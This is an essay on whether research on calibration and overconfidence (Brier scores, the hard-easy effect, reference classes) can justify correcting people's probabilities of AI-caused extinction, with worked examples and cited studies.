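# Do findings about calibration apply to probabilities of AI-caused extinction?

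## What calibration is and what it would mean for it to carry over

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people give to events match how often those events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. People have checked forecasts this way since at least 1906, when the government astronomer of Western Australia graded 1,951 weather predictions by how confident he was in them and then counted how many were right (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, *Calibration of Probabilities*, 1976). Psychologists took up the subject in the 1950s and have mostly found that people are overconfident.

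Some people now apply that finding to the question of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction, which is far from any question the psychologists asked. They argue that people are overconfident on questions that someone can check, and that probabilities of extinction also come from people. They conclude that those probabilities are probably overconfident too, and that anyone who holds one should moderate it.

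The essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* presents the argument through two characters, Alice and Bob. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what human minds can.) Alice thinks an AI takeover is very likely. Bob replies that humans are bad at predicting the future, especially novel technologies, so her estimate is overconfident and should be low. The essay describes real conversations like this one with different numbers. In one, Bob's estimate was 0.5% and Alice's was about 10%. In another, Bob's was 10% and Alice's was 90%. The 10% estimate was therefore treated as overconfident in the first conversation and moderate in the second.

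A good deal of evidence supports Bob's first premise. Egan (2024), in *The UK is overconfident*, gave 2,024 British adults 30 true-or-false statements each, such as that Bangalore is a city in Australia. Their average confidence was 83%, but they got only 68% right. Professionals can do worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian security officials, and the statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. But Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined over 1,500 forecasts by a Canadian strategic intelligence unit and found them well calibrated, with small errors that were mainly towards too little confidence.

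### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A single credence cannot be miscalibrated, even if someone gives 70% to a claim that turns out false, because three in ten such claims should be false. Calibration can be measured only across many credences, so a researcher collects probabilities for many questions with known answers, groups them by the number stated, and calculates what share of each group came true.

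Take two imaginary forecasters, Ines and Tom, who each judge 300 claims and use only three probabilities.

| Probability stated | Claims | Came true (Ines) | Came true (Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Ines and Tom were both overconfident by 15 percentage points on the 100 claims at 90%, of which 75 came true. Ines's 10% claims came true more than 10% of the time, so her probabilities were too extreme at both ends, while Tom's were too high across the whole range.

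Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, but her forecasts would be useless for telling wet days from dry ones.

The Brier score takes in both. In its modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. For the 100 claims at 90% the sum is:

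(75 × (0.9 − 1)² + 25 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 100 = (0.75 + 20.25) / 100 = 0.21

If Ines had said 75% for the same claims, she would have scored 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of her 15-point error. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

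The meteorologist Allan Murphy later split the Brier score into parts, and Lichtenstein and her co-authors give the algebra. The score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, so a forecaster can score well without being well calibrated. Over all 300 claims, Tom is worse calibrated than Ines, with a penalty of 0.030 against her 0.015, but his Brier score is better, at 0.167 against 0.223. Most of his advantage comes from discrimination, where his credit is 0.089 and hers is 0.042.

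Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers use "overconfidence" for three things: thinking one did better than one did, thinking one did better than other people, and being too sure that one's answer is right. The last, which they call overprecision, is the one that matters here. Overprecise people give probabilities that are too extreme and ranges that are too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues write in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, the range can contain it as little as half the time.

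Bob's charge is also partly normative, and counting hits and misses cannot settle that part. Dorst, in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, reserves "overconfident" for a credence closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants, and shows that a perfectly reasonable person can still be badly calibrated. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the first toss, the right credence in heads is 60% for each toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will. Forecasts that all depend on one hidden fact can go wrong together in the same way.

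### Three things that might carry over

The word "so" in Bob's argument covers up to three different claims about what holds on a new kind of question.

- Transfer of direction: the average error keeps its sign. If people are too sure about capital cities, they are also too sure about extinction.
- Transfer of ranking: the people who do better on checkable questions also do better on the new kind. If Ana beats Karl at forecasting elections, her credence in extinction deserves more trust than his.
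- Transfer of amount: the correction keeps its size. If claims at 90% come true 75% of the time in a quiz, a 90% credence in extinction should become 75%.

Bob needs the first claim to call Alice overconfident, and something like the third to tell her what probability she should hold. The second claim instead supports asking whoever has the best record, without assessing Alice's arguments.

Having one of the three does not guarantee having the others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave two-choice general-knowledge questions to 50 graduate students in psychology, then divided the students into best and worst and the questions into easy and hard. The best students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, and the worst students were substantially overconfident on the hard ones. The best students scored higher on both kinds of question, though partly because the researchers had selected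 them by their scores on the same test.

In an older experiment by Stuart Oskamp, undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists looked at personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident in general but underconfident on the easy profiles, where 87% of their judgments were right and their average confidence was 83%. The ranking of the judges could have stayed the same despite this change. A ranking can also change when the direction of the error stays the same. For example, everyone in an office may be too sure about both football and elections, while the best judge of football is the worst judge of elections.

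The amount is the least likely of the three to carry over. In a simulated production-scheduling game that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 32 graduate students set limits for quantities one, two or three days ahead. The true value fell outside their limits 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three. If the limits were the usual 1% and 99% points, it should have fallen outside them 2% of the time however far ahead the students looked. The students would then have been overconfident at all three distances, by an amount that depended heavily on the distance.

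Corrections do not transfer well between groups either. Friedman compares his security officials with volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics. When the volunteers said 95%, the event happened about 85% of the time. That gap of 10 points compares with 32 points for the officials when they said 90%. Correcting the volunteers' forecasts by the officials' error would have made those forecasts much worse.

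Friedman does have one result that favours some carry-over. The officials showed similar biases whether they judged the future or present facts, and whether they answered in numbers or in words. But all the questions were about international affairs and had answers that someone could look up, so the result is evidence of carry-over only between fairly similar tasks.

### Which way "overconfident" points

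Suppose the direction of the error carries over, so that people are too sure about extinction just as they are about trivia. Should they raise or lower the probability they give to extinction?

If someone who puts the probability of extinction at 99% is overconfident, they should lower it. But a person who puts it at 1% is 99% confident of survival, so correcting for overconfidence should raise their probability of extinction. Most of the people Bob would like to see prevail are in that position.

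Ines and Tom make the problem concrete. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a formula for correcting a forecaster from her record, in which r is the probability she states and c the frequency with which such claims come true:

log(c / (1 − c)) = A + B × log(r / (1 − r))

The quantity r / (1 − r) is the odds, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The constant A moves every probability in the same direction, up or down, and B moves them all towards the middle or out towards the ends. For Ines, A is 0 and B is 1/2, so the formula takes the square root of her odds. For Tom, B is 1 and A has the value that divides his odds by three. Either correction turns 90% into 75%. Applied to a 1% credence, Ines's gives about 9% and Tom's about 0.3%. These differ by a factor of more than 25, and we can't tell from the row at 90% which is right.

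Both patterns occur among real forecasters. In a set of 4,138 rain forecasts that Root published in 1962, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, like Ines's. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 were more like Tom, giving probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect that they were hedging, since the public minds a false forecast of rain less than rain that wasn't forecast.

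For rare dangers, some evidence supports Tom. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their risk of getting cancer, of being injured in a terrorist attack and of dying within the year. They class these errors as *under*confidence, because the good outcome was likely and people were not sure enough of it. Friedman's officials leaned towards false positives, which he connects with overestimating the chance of changes to the status quo, and extinction would be a very large change. These findings give a reason to lower a credence in extinction, but that reason is a bias towards alarm rather than excessive certainty.

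Forecasters who moderate their probabilities must also decide what to moderate them towards. One answer is 50%, on the ground that nobody knows anything about the question. A critic in the comments on the post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* objects that spreading probability evenly over the possibilities gives different results depending on how one divides them up. Extinction gets half the probability if the only outcomes are survival and extinction, but it is one possibility among billions if outcomes are sorted by the number of people left alive.

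Another answer is the frequency in some reference class, a set of past cases used as a guide. A commenter on the Alice and Bob essay proposes technologies made for economic benefit, nearly all of which have turned out somewhere between tolerable and very good. The essay itself compares AI with new software, which usually fails on its first run, and with computer security, where a system is no safer because nobody understands it. If safety requires many things to go right, being wrong about the details mostly makes matters worse. The essay also allows for errors in the other direction, and sketches how someone might go from 99% to 90% after listing surprises that could help, such as regulation that provides ten more years. That reduction rests on the particular surprises, not on a general finding about human overconfidence. The essay is right not to rely on such a finding, which cannot justify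 changing Alice's probability until someone has said what value it should move toward.

### Four ways the extinction question differs

The studies so far concern quizzes, weather, hospital patients and world affairs. Questions about AI-caused extinction differ from these in four ways, any of which might prevent one kind of transfer but not another.

1. It has no precedent. Rain has fallen many times, and a forecaster can count how often. Humanity has never gone extinct, so any frequency has to come from cases of some other kind.
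2. The horizon is long. The Salt Lake City forecasters looked 12 hours ahead, while credences in extinction often concern the coming decades or the whole century.
3. Nobody could record the outcome. If the event happens, no one is left to mark the forecasts, and those who survive to do the marking will only ever find that it has not happened yet.
4. People form the belief in a different way. A quiz player searches her memory, and a weather forecaster works from charts and finds out the next day how she did. Alice arrived at her number by imagining how the development of AGI might go and noticing that every plausible story she could think of ended in a takeover.

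## Why people are miscalibrated, and what each explanation predicts for a new question

Whether overconfidence carries over to a new kind of question depends on what causes it. If people are overconfident on quizzes because quiz writers like tricky questions, that is little evidence that Alice is overconfident about extinction. But if the cause is that people rarely think of ways they could be wrong, she may well be overconfident too. Psychologists have proposed both explanations and several others, and some of their experiments can distinguish between them.

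### Tricky questions

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) describes the steps by which someone decides whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants.

1. She tries to remember. If she recalls that Bonn has more than 290,000 people and Heidelberg fewer than 200,000, she answers Bonn and is 100% sure. Her memory may be wrong, which explains some of the mistakes people make when they claim certainty.
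2. If memory fails, she thinks of a larger class that both cities belong to, such as all German cities, and looks for a cue, meaning a fact that tends to go with size. One cue is having a football team in the top league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, when only one city of a pair had such a team, that city was the larger 91% of the time.
3. If the cue doesn't separate the two cities, she tries the next best one, and stops at the first that does. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so she might get as far as remembering that Bonn was the capital.
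4. She chooses the city that the cue favours, and her confidence equals the cue's success rate as she has learned it from experience. If no cue works, she guesses and says 50%.

Someone who follows these steps will be well calibrated on randomly drawn pairs of German cities if she has learned the success rates correctly. But she will be overconfident if the pairs are chosen for being tricky, as quiz writers often do. A quiz might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north because almost everyone gets it wrong (it's Rome), but it would leave out Berlin and Rome because that pair is too easy.

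Gigerenzer and his co-authors tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, the students' average confidence was 66.7% and they got 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by about 14 points. On 300 questions made by pairing 25 randomly drawn cities, their average confidence was 70.8% and they got 71.7% right, so they were underconfident by about one point. Warning half the students beforehand that most people overestimate their knowledge made no difference. In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence was 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions and 2 to 4 points on the city questions.

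After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge block, these estimates were on average only about one answer too low, even though the same students had been far too confident in their individual answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation is that a question about a whole block makes people think of earlier quizzes, while a question about Bonn makes them think of cities. We can't ask Alice how many of 50 such predictions she would expect to get right, because there aren't 50 comparable extinctions to make predictions about.

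Peter Juslin had a similar theory, which *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) later tested against a much larger body of results. It compared 35 sets of two-choice questions drawn at random from a defined class, such as all the countries in the world, with 95 sets that researchers had selected in other ways. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 72% of the random questions right and 64% of the selected ones, so their overconfidence was 1 point and 9 points respectively. This is good evidence that much of the overconfidence in quizzes comes from how the questions are chosen. Question selection probably doesn't explain all of it, since Harvey (1997) reports that some overconfidence remains when researchers sample their questions properly.

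Nobody drew the extinction question at random from a list, and it's hard to say what would be on such a list. Someone could argue that it resembles the question about New York and Rome, and that people find it interesting because the usual cue may fail. That cue would be that no earlier technology has killed everyone, which makes people confident of survival. If the question is a trick one, they should raise their probability of extinction. But a person who relies on a different cue, such as the tendency of more capable species to displace less capable ones, would have to lower theirs.

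The theory also assumes that people have seen enough cases to learn how reliable their cues are, and that they answer without long reflection. Neither is true of Alice. The theory therefore weakens the case for calling her overconfident, but gives no reason to think she is well calibrated.

### Random error in reports

People who judge the same evidence twice often give slightly different numbers. This alone can make an unbiased person look overconfident.

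In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error can produce two seemingly contradictory results at once. In experiments on how people revise their opinions, researchers know the right probability and group the answers by it, and they generally find that people are underconfident. In quizzes, researchers group the answers by the probability that people state, and they generally find that people are overconfident.

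A hypothetical forecaster, Rosa, judges claims with true chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, in equal numbers. Half the time she reports the true chance. A quarter of the time her report is 10 points too high, and a quarter of the time it is 10 points too low.

| Rosa reports | True chances behind the report | Share that come true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | all 80% | 80% |
| 80% | two thirds 80%, one third 70% | about 77% |
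| 70% | half 70%, a quarter 60%, a quarter 80% | 70% |
| 60% | two thirds 60%, one third 70% | about 63% |
| 50% | all 60% | 60% |

Rosa's reports and the true chances both average 70%, so she has no bias. But her high reports are too high and her low ones too low, as if she were overconfident. This apparent overconfidence would disappear if a researcher who knew the true chances grouped her answers by those chances instead of by her reports. For example, her reports on claims with a true chance of 80% average exactly 80%. Grouped this way, she could even look underconfident near the top of the scale, because any error about a claim that is certain to be true can only lower her report.

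Real answers look a lot like this. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory, assuming that people's underlying judgments were unbiased and only their reports contained errors. The model matched the calibration curve very closely when the typical reporting error was about 14 percentage points. Harvey objects that people who explain overconfidence this way use the word to mean something other than what psychologists set out to explain. That's a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't help us correct Alice's number, because a correction taken from a calibration curve will include whatever the random error contributed.

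How much someone should correct an 80% report from Rosa depends on the spread of true chances among the claims she judges, even if she makes the same errors. In the example, the correction is about 3 points. If every claim had a true chance of 70%, the correction would be 10 points, because every 80% report would be 10 points too high. If true chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% were equally common, no correction would be needed.

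Nobody knows that spread for extinction, and even the direction of the correction depends on it. Suppose Rosa makes her usual errors and reports a 10% chance of some catastrophe. If nine in ten comparable catastrophes have a true chance of zero and the rest 10%, then the catastrophes she puts at 10% will happen about 2% of the time. If nine in ten have a true chance of 20% and the rest 10%, they will happen about 18% of the time. Random error is a reason to move a report towards the average for similar questions, but we would still need to know which questions are similar to the one about extinction.

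### Strong evidence that may not be reliable

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, think people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the letter is, and weight is how credible its writer is. If they are right, people should be overconfident when the evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when there is a lot of undramatic evidence.

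Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes the experiments behind this. In one of them, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters for the right answer:

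odds that the coin favours heads = (0.6 / 0.4)^(heads − tails)

Three heads and no tails give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, and so do ten heads and seven tails. The students' median answers were 85% for the small sample and 59.5% for the large one. When the right answer was 88%, their median was 92.5% after five heads in five spins and 64.5% after eleven heads in seventeen. Random error can't easily explain that last pair, because it should affect two samples with the same right answer in much the same way, yet one median was a little too high and the other was more than 20 points too low.

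People gave too little weight to background frequencies, much as they did to sample size. In another experiment, half of a group of 40 students learned that a type of coin was nine times as likely to favour tails as heads, and then saw eight heads in ten spins. The correct probability that the coin favoured heads was 55%, but their median answer was 80%. The other half learned that the coin was nine times as likely to favour heads, and then saw five heads in ten spins. The correct probability was 90%, but their median answer was 60%.

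The bias can also persist when money is at stake. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* describes laboratory markets in which traders with strong but unreliable information systematically lost money to traders with weak but reliable information.

Alice seems prone to this kind of overconfidence. Her stories all ended the same way, which makes her evidence very strong, but nobody knows how reliable such stories are. She may also be giving too little weight to how rarely species as widespread as ours die out suddenly. But Bob could be overconfident in the same way if he is impressed that every past prediction of human extinction has failed. That record is as one-sided as Alice's stories and may have as little to do with AI.

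So the explanation predicts that both of them are too sure, in opposite directions, unless someone can show that one has more reliable evidence. It gives no usable figure for how far either should move. In the coin experiment, participants gave strength nearly six times as much influence as weight, when the two should have counted equally. The researchers could measure this only because they could calculate the right answers. Tversky accepts that real-life evidence often doesn't divide neatly into strength and weight.

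### Hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and are often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that overconfidence gave way to underconfidence when people got around 75% of answers right. The effect might seem to show that Alice is overconfident, since few questions are harder than whether AI will kill everyone.

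Griffin and Tversky used the effect to argue against the theory about tricky questions. The Konstanz students got 72% of the city questions right and only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so perhaps they were less overconfident about cities because those questions were easier. Griffin and Tversky then asked people about American states, including topics on which people got only about half the answers right, and found overconfidence again.

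Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and these produced the same overconfidence. That shows the subject of the questions wasn't responsible, but it fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation just as well, because the 50 questions were both selected and hard.

Juslin and colleagues had enough data to separate the effect of selecting questions from the effect of difficulty. They matched the randomly drawn sets on which people got less than 70% right with selected sets of the same difficulty. People got about 65% right on average in both groups, but they were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and by 5 points on the random ones. Selection therefore matters apart from difficulty, although people were still somewhat overconfident on hard questions drawn at random.

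Juslin and his co-authors think much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact of how researchers measure it, for three reasons.

- *The ends of the scale.* In a two-choice quiz people state a confidence between 50% and 100%. If they get half the answers right, their average confidence can't be lower than that, so they can look overconfident but not underconfident. If they get everything right, the opposite holds.
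- *Counting luck twice.* Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of answers right. If a set of questions happens to go badly, the share right falls and overconfidence rises by the same amount, so the set looks both harder and more overconfident.
- *Imperfect estimates.* People who do extremely well have more room to underestimate their results than to overestimate them, and people who do extremely badly have more room to overestimate. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that this happens whenever people's estimates don't correlate perfectly with their results.

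They corrected for the first two in 17 data sets from their own laboratory. To avoid counting luck twice, they used some of the questions to measure difficulty and the rest to measure overconfidence. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about 6 points on average for every 10-point drop in the percentage of questions people got right. Afterwards it rose by about 2 points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. They warn that each correction depends on assumptions and that the errors may add up. Still, either correction alone made the effect much smaller.

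Even if the effect is entirely real, it is difficult to apply to Alice, because nobody can tell beforehand which side of the 75% line the extinction question belongs on. A question is hard in this sense when few people choose the right answer, however hard or easy it is to think about. If humanity survives the century, everyone who thought survival more likely than not will have been right, and the question will turn out to have been easy for them.

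### Not thinking of ways to be wrong

Perhaps people are too sure of an answer because, once they have chosen it, they think mostly about why it's right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this with two experiments.

In the first, 73 volunteers answered ten two-choice general-knowledge questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers, and rate the strength of each reason, before choosing. Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, because their average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%.

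The improvement in the first experiment might only reflect extra effort or the order of the questions, since everyone had answered the ordinary ones first. The second experiment tested both explanations with 200 volunteers, who chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. The order of the questions made no difference, and neither did writing a reason in favour, which is probably close to what people do anyway. Writing a reason against the chosen answer reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop was not statistically significant on its own, but the miscalibration part of the Brier score improved significantly.

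Writing one reason for and one against had no significant effect, which Koriat and colleagues had not expected. They noticed that the reasons against often just qualified the reasons in favour. People also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 volunteers asked to give contrary reasons, because they had written only or mostly supporting ones.

Juslin and colleagues are sceptical of this explanation. If people search their memories mainly for support, they should be overconfident on most sets of questions, yet average overconfidence on randomly drawn questions is close to zero. It would also be strange if people began to search for contrary evidence whenever the questions got easier. Koriat and his co-authors used selected questions, so tricky wording or misleading cues may have produced some of the overconfidence that their volunteers then reduced.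 But a theory based only on tricky questions doesn't explain why giving a reason against an answer reduces overconfidence when giving a reason for it doesn't.

In 2023, the psychologist Don Moore traced overprecision to people not knowing the ways they are wrong. Moore and Healy had already found that overprecision was more persistent than the other two forms of overconfidence. That would make sense if Moore's explanation is right, because people can't easily allow for mistakes that haven't occurred to them.

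This explanation gives the best reason of any here to expect the direction of the error to carry over to a new question. It doesn't need a quiz writer or a set of similar questions, and it applies to long reflection as well as quick answers. If Alice has thought mainly about how AI could take over, she should look for ways things could go well, which may make her less sure. Someone who puts extinction at 1% should look for ways humanity could fail to survive.

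The same tendency can make people underconfident. Tversky also reports an experiment in which 50 students judged whether a spun coin was one that landed heads 60% of the time or one that did so 25% of the time. After seven heads in twelve spins, the correct probability that it was the 60% coin was 95%, but the students' median answer was 65%. They seem to have noticed that the result was unremarkable for the 60% coin, but not that it would be very surprising for the 25% coin. Alice could be underconfident in the same way if the evidence fits her view only moderately well but fits every other view much worse.

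The size of the correction is even less certain. Writing down all the reasons reduced overconfidence by about 6 points in the first experiment, and writing one contrary reason reduced it by about 2 in the second. Both experiments used questions with only two possible answers. How much Alice should change her probability depends on how many possibilities she has missed and how likely they are, which a quiz can't measure.

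| Explanation | Predicted error on extinction | Could the size of the correction carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Tricky questions | No clear direction, because there is no set to sample from | No, it depends on how someone chose the questions |
| Random error in reports | Away from the average true chance of similar questions, which may be higher or lower | Only if the errors and the spread of true chances were known and similar |
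| Strength over weight | Too sure of whatever striking but unreliable evidence supports | No, nobody can calculate the right answer to compare |
| Hard-easy effect | Too sure if the question is hard, not sure enough if it is easy | No, and much of the measured effect may be an artefact |
| Neglected alternatives | Usually too sure of the favoured answer, whether extinction or survival | No, it depends on what each person has missed |

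## Whether a track record can say anything about a single unprecedented event

If people overlook the ways they could be wrong about capital cities, they may do the same with AI. Bob can then criticise Alice's estimate without knowing anything about AI. Some critics of extinction forecasts reject this kind of inference because they think results on ordinary questions are not evidence for or against a forecast of an unprecedented event.

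### An accurate forecaster announces an alien landing

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a forecaster who has been very accurate about elections and now announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They argue that her record wouldn't convince anyone that a landing is more likely, because aliens are too different from elections for her skill to carry over. AI-caused extinction is also very different from anything people have forecast and checked, so they conclude that there is no evidence that anyone is skilled at estimating its probability.

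Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that two of them fail for AI. She can point to past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no past cases of AI-caused extinction. She can reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to work out how often a large one should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will handle it. Her track record matters because theAI forecaster is left with the third way, which is to offer her own judgement and ask people to trust it because of that record.

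The more closely past cases resemble a new one, the more useful they are for estimating its probability. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, the estimated risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer looks at. Choosing similar cases is harder in world politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the problem is much worse for extinction by AI. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but the two argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

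The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) explains why a track record is useful in more ordinary cases. Suppose a superforecaster, someone with a record of top accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, gives a ceasefire a 17% chance. The number is informative because she has been well calibrated on hundreds of other questions. She could build that record because the questions had short horizons, similar events had happened before, and she could correct her mistakes as she went, but none of these conditions holds for extinction.

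The argument has two premises:

1. A record is evidence about a new forecast only to the extent that the new event resembles the old ones.
2. Nothing that people have forecast and checked resembles AI-caused extinction closely enough.

The second premise is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They also think that someone who has been good at predicting AI milestones will probably be good at predicting more of them. Part of the disagreement about extinction is over how soon AI will become very capable, so a good record on milestones should make a forecaster somewhat more credible on that question, even if it doesn't make them more credible on whether people will keep control.

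A more basic objection to the first premise is that a habit such as overlooking ways to be wrong could affect forecasts of very different events. The premise is more plausible for skill that depends on knowing a subject, such as how voters behave.

Even in the alien example, a good track record could make the forecaster's announcement strong evidence. Suppose the chance of a landing in any given year is one in a billion, and she is a thousand times as likely to announce a landing when one is coming as when none is. Her announcement should then raise the chance to about one in a million. We would still ignore her, because a good record can't make up for such a low starting probability. People disagree about whether extinction by AI has a starting probability that low.

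If Narayanan and Kapoor had to put any weight on estimates of extinction, they would prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. This preference assumes that the forecasters' advantage carries over, at least weakly, to questions about extinction. They add that even the forecasters' estimates may be far too high, and that scores on ordinary questions would hardly reveal the error.

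### Choosing a class for extinction

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty of finding similar cases affects every main interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probability by counting. He made an exception for versions that avoid the difficulty by giving no useful guidance.

- *Frequency.* The probability of an event is how often such events happen in some class. Every event belongs to many classes, and the frequency differs between them.
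- *Equally possible cases.* The probability is the share of possible cases in which the event happens. It depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
- *Evidential support.* The probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Someone still has to decide which evidence to include and how to describe it.
- *Physical tendency.* The probability is the tendency of a set-up, such as a coin and the hand that tosses it, to produce a result. It depends on which features count as part of the set-up.
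- *Degree of belief.* The probability is how confident someone is, and her credences only have to be consistent with one another. This avoids the problem, but leaves it unclear why anyone should act on her number. If she must also match her credences to known frequencies, she has to choose a class again.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on Hájek to argue, similarly, that calling a probability a credence doesn't settle which facts about the world should constrain it.

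The Cosmos Institute applies Hájek's argument to extinction by AI, which could be described as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and the institute finds no principled way to choose among them. But Hájek's argument applies equally to ceasefires and car accidents, so it can't be what makes extinction special. Extinction is different because forecasters can't learn from repeated outcomes that they chose a bad reference class, as a car insurer soon would. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case, which is what extinction is.

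In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) examined how much the choice of reference class matters. He collected classes that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to and calculated a range and a weighted average for each. The figures below are for the impact of superhuman AI over fifty years.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
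| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

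He combined these in different ways and got starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of more than 1,600 times.

Even within one class, a lot depends on judgement. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so for earlier inventions Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that keeps the estimate above zero. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, it gives:

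estimated chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5 / (n + 1)

If ten earlier inventions seemed threatening, the estimate is about 4.5%. If eighty did, it is about 0.6%. Another common starting assumption, that every possible rate is equally likely, would give 1 / (n + 2), or about 8.3% after ten inventions. All these calculations use the same historical record and differ only in which inventions count as threatening and in the starting assumption.

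Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a new reference class. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results suggests what range is reasonable. The exercise also shows what people have to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people who give more weight to what humans have done to other animals will be more worried.

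He offers his figures as a starting point that people should adjust after considering the arguments. They are evidence against very high estimates, since few of his classes support a probability of extinction above one half. But they don't help much in choosing between Bob's estimate of 0.5% and Alice's of about 10%, because both lie well inside the range.

### Choosing a class for the forecaster

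Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who evaluates a forecaster also has to choose a class. Mira, an imaginary forecaster, gives AI-caused extinction a 5% chance. She has given the same probability to 400 other events whose outcomes can be checked.

| Events to which Mira gave 5% | Number | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Advances or failures in technology | 60 | 9 | 15% |
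| Disasters | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Disasters caused by technology | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Across all the forecasts to which Mira gave a 5% chance, the events happened 5% of the time. Her 5% was too low for technology and too high for disasters. Extinction by AI would be a disaster caused by technology, but she has made only four forecasts of that kind. Even if 15% of such events happened, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in four. So her record might support leaving her 5% alone, tripling it or reducing it to nearly nothing, depending on which forecasts we count.

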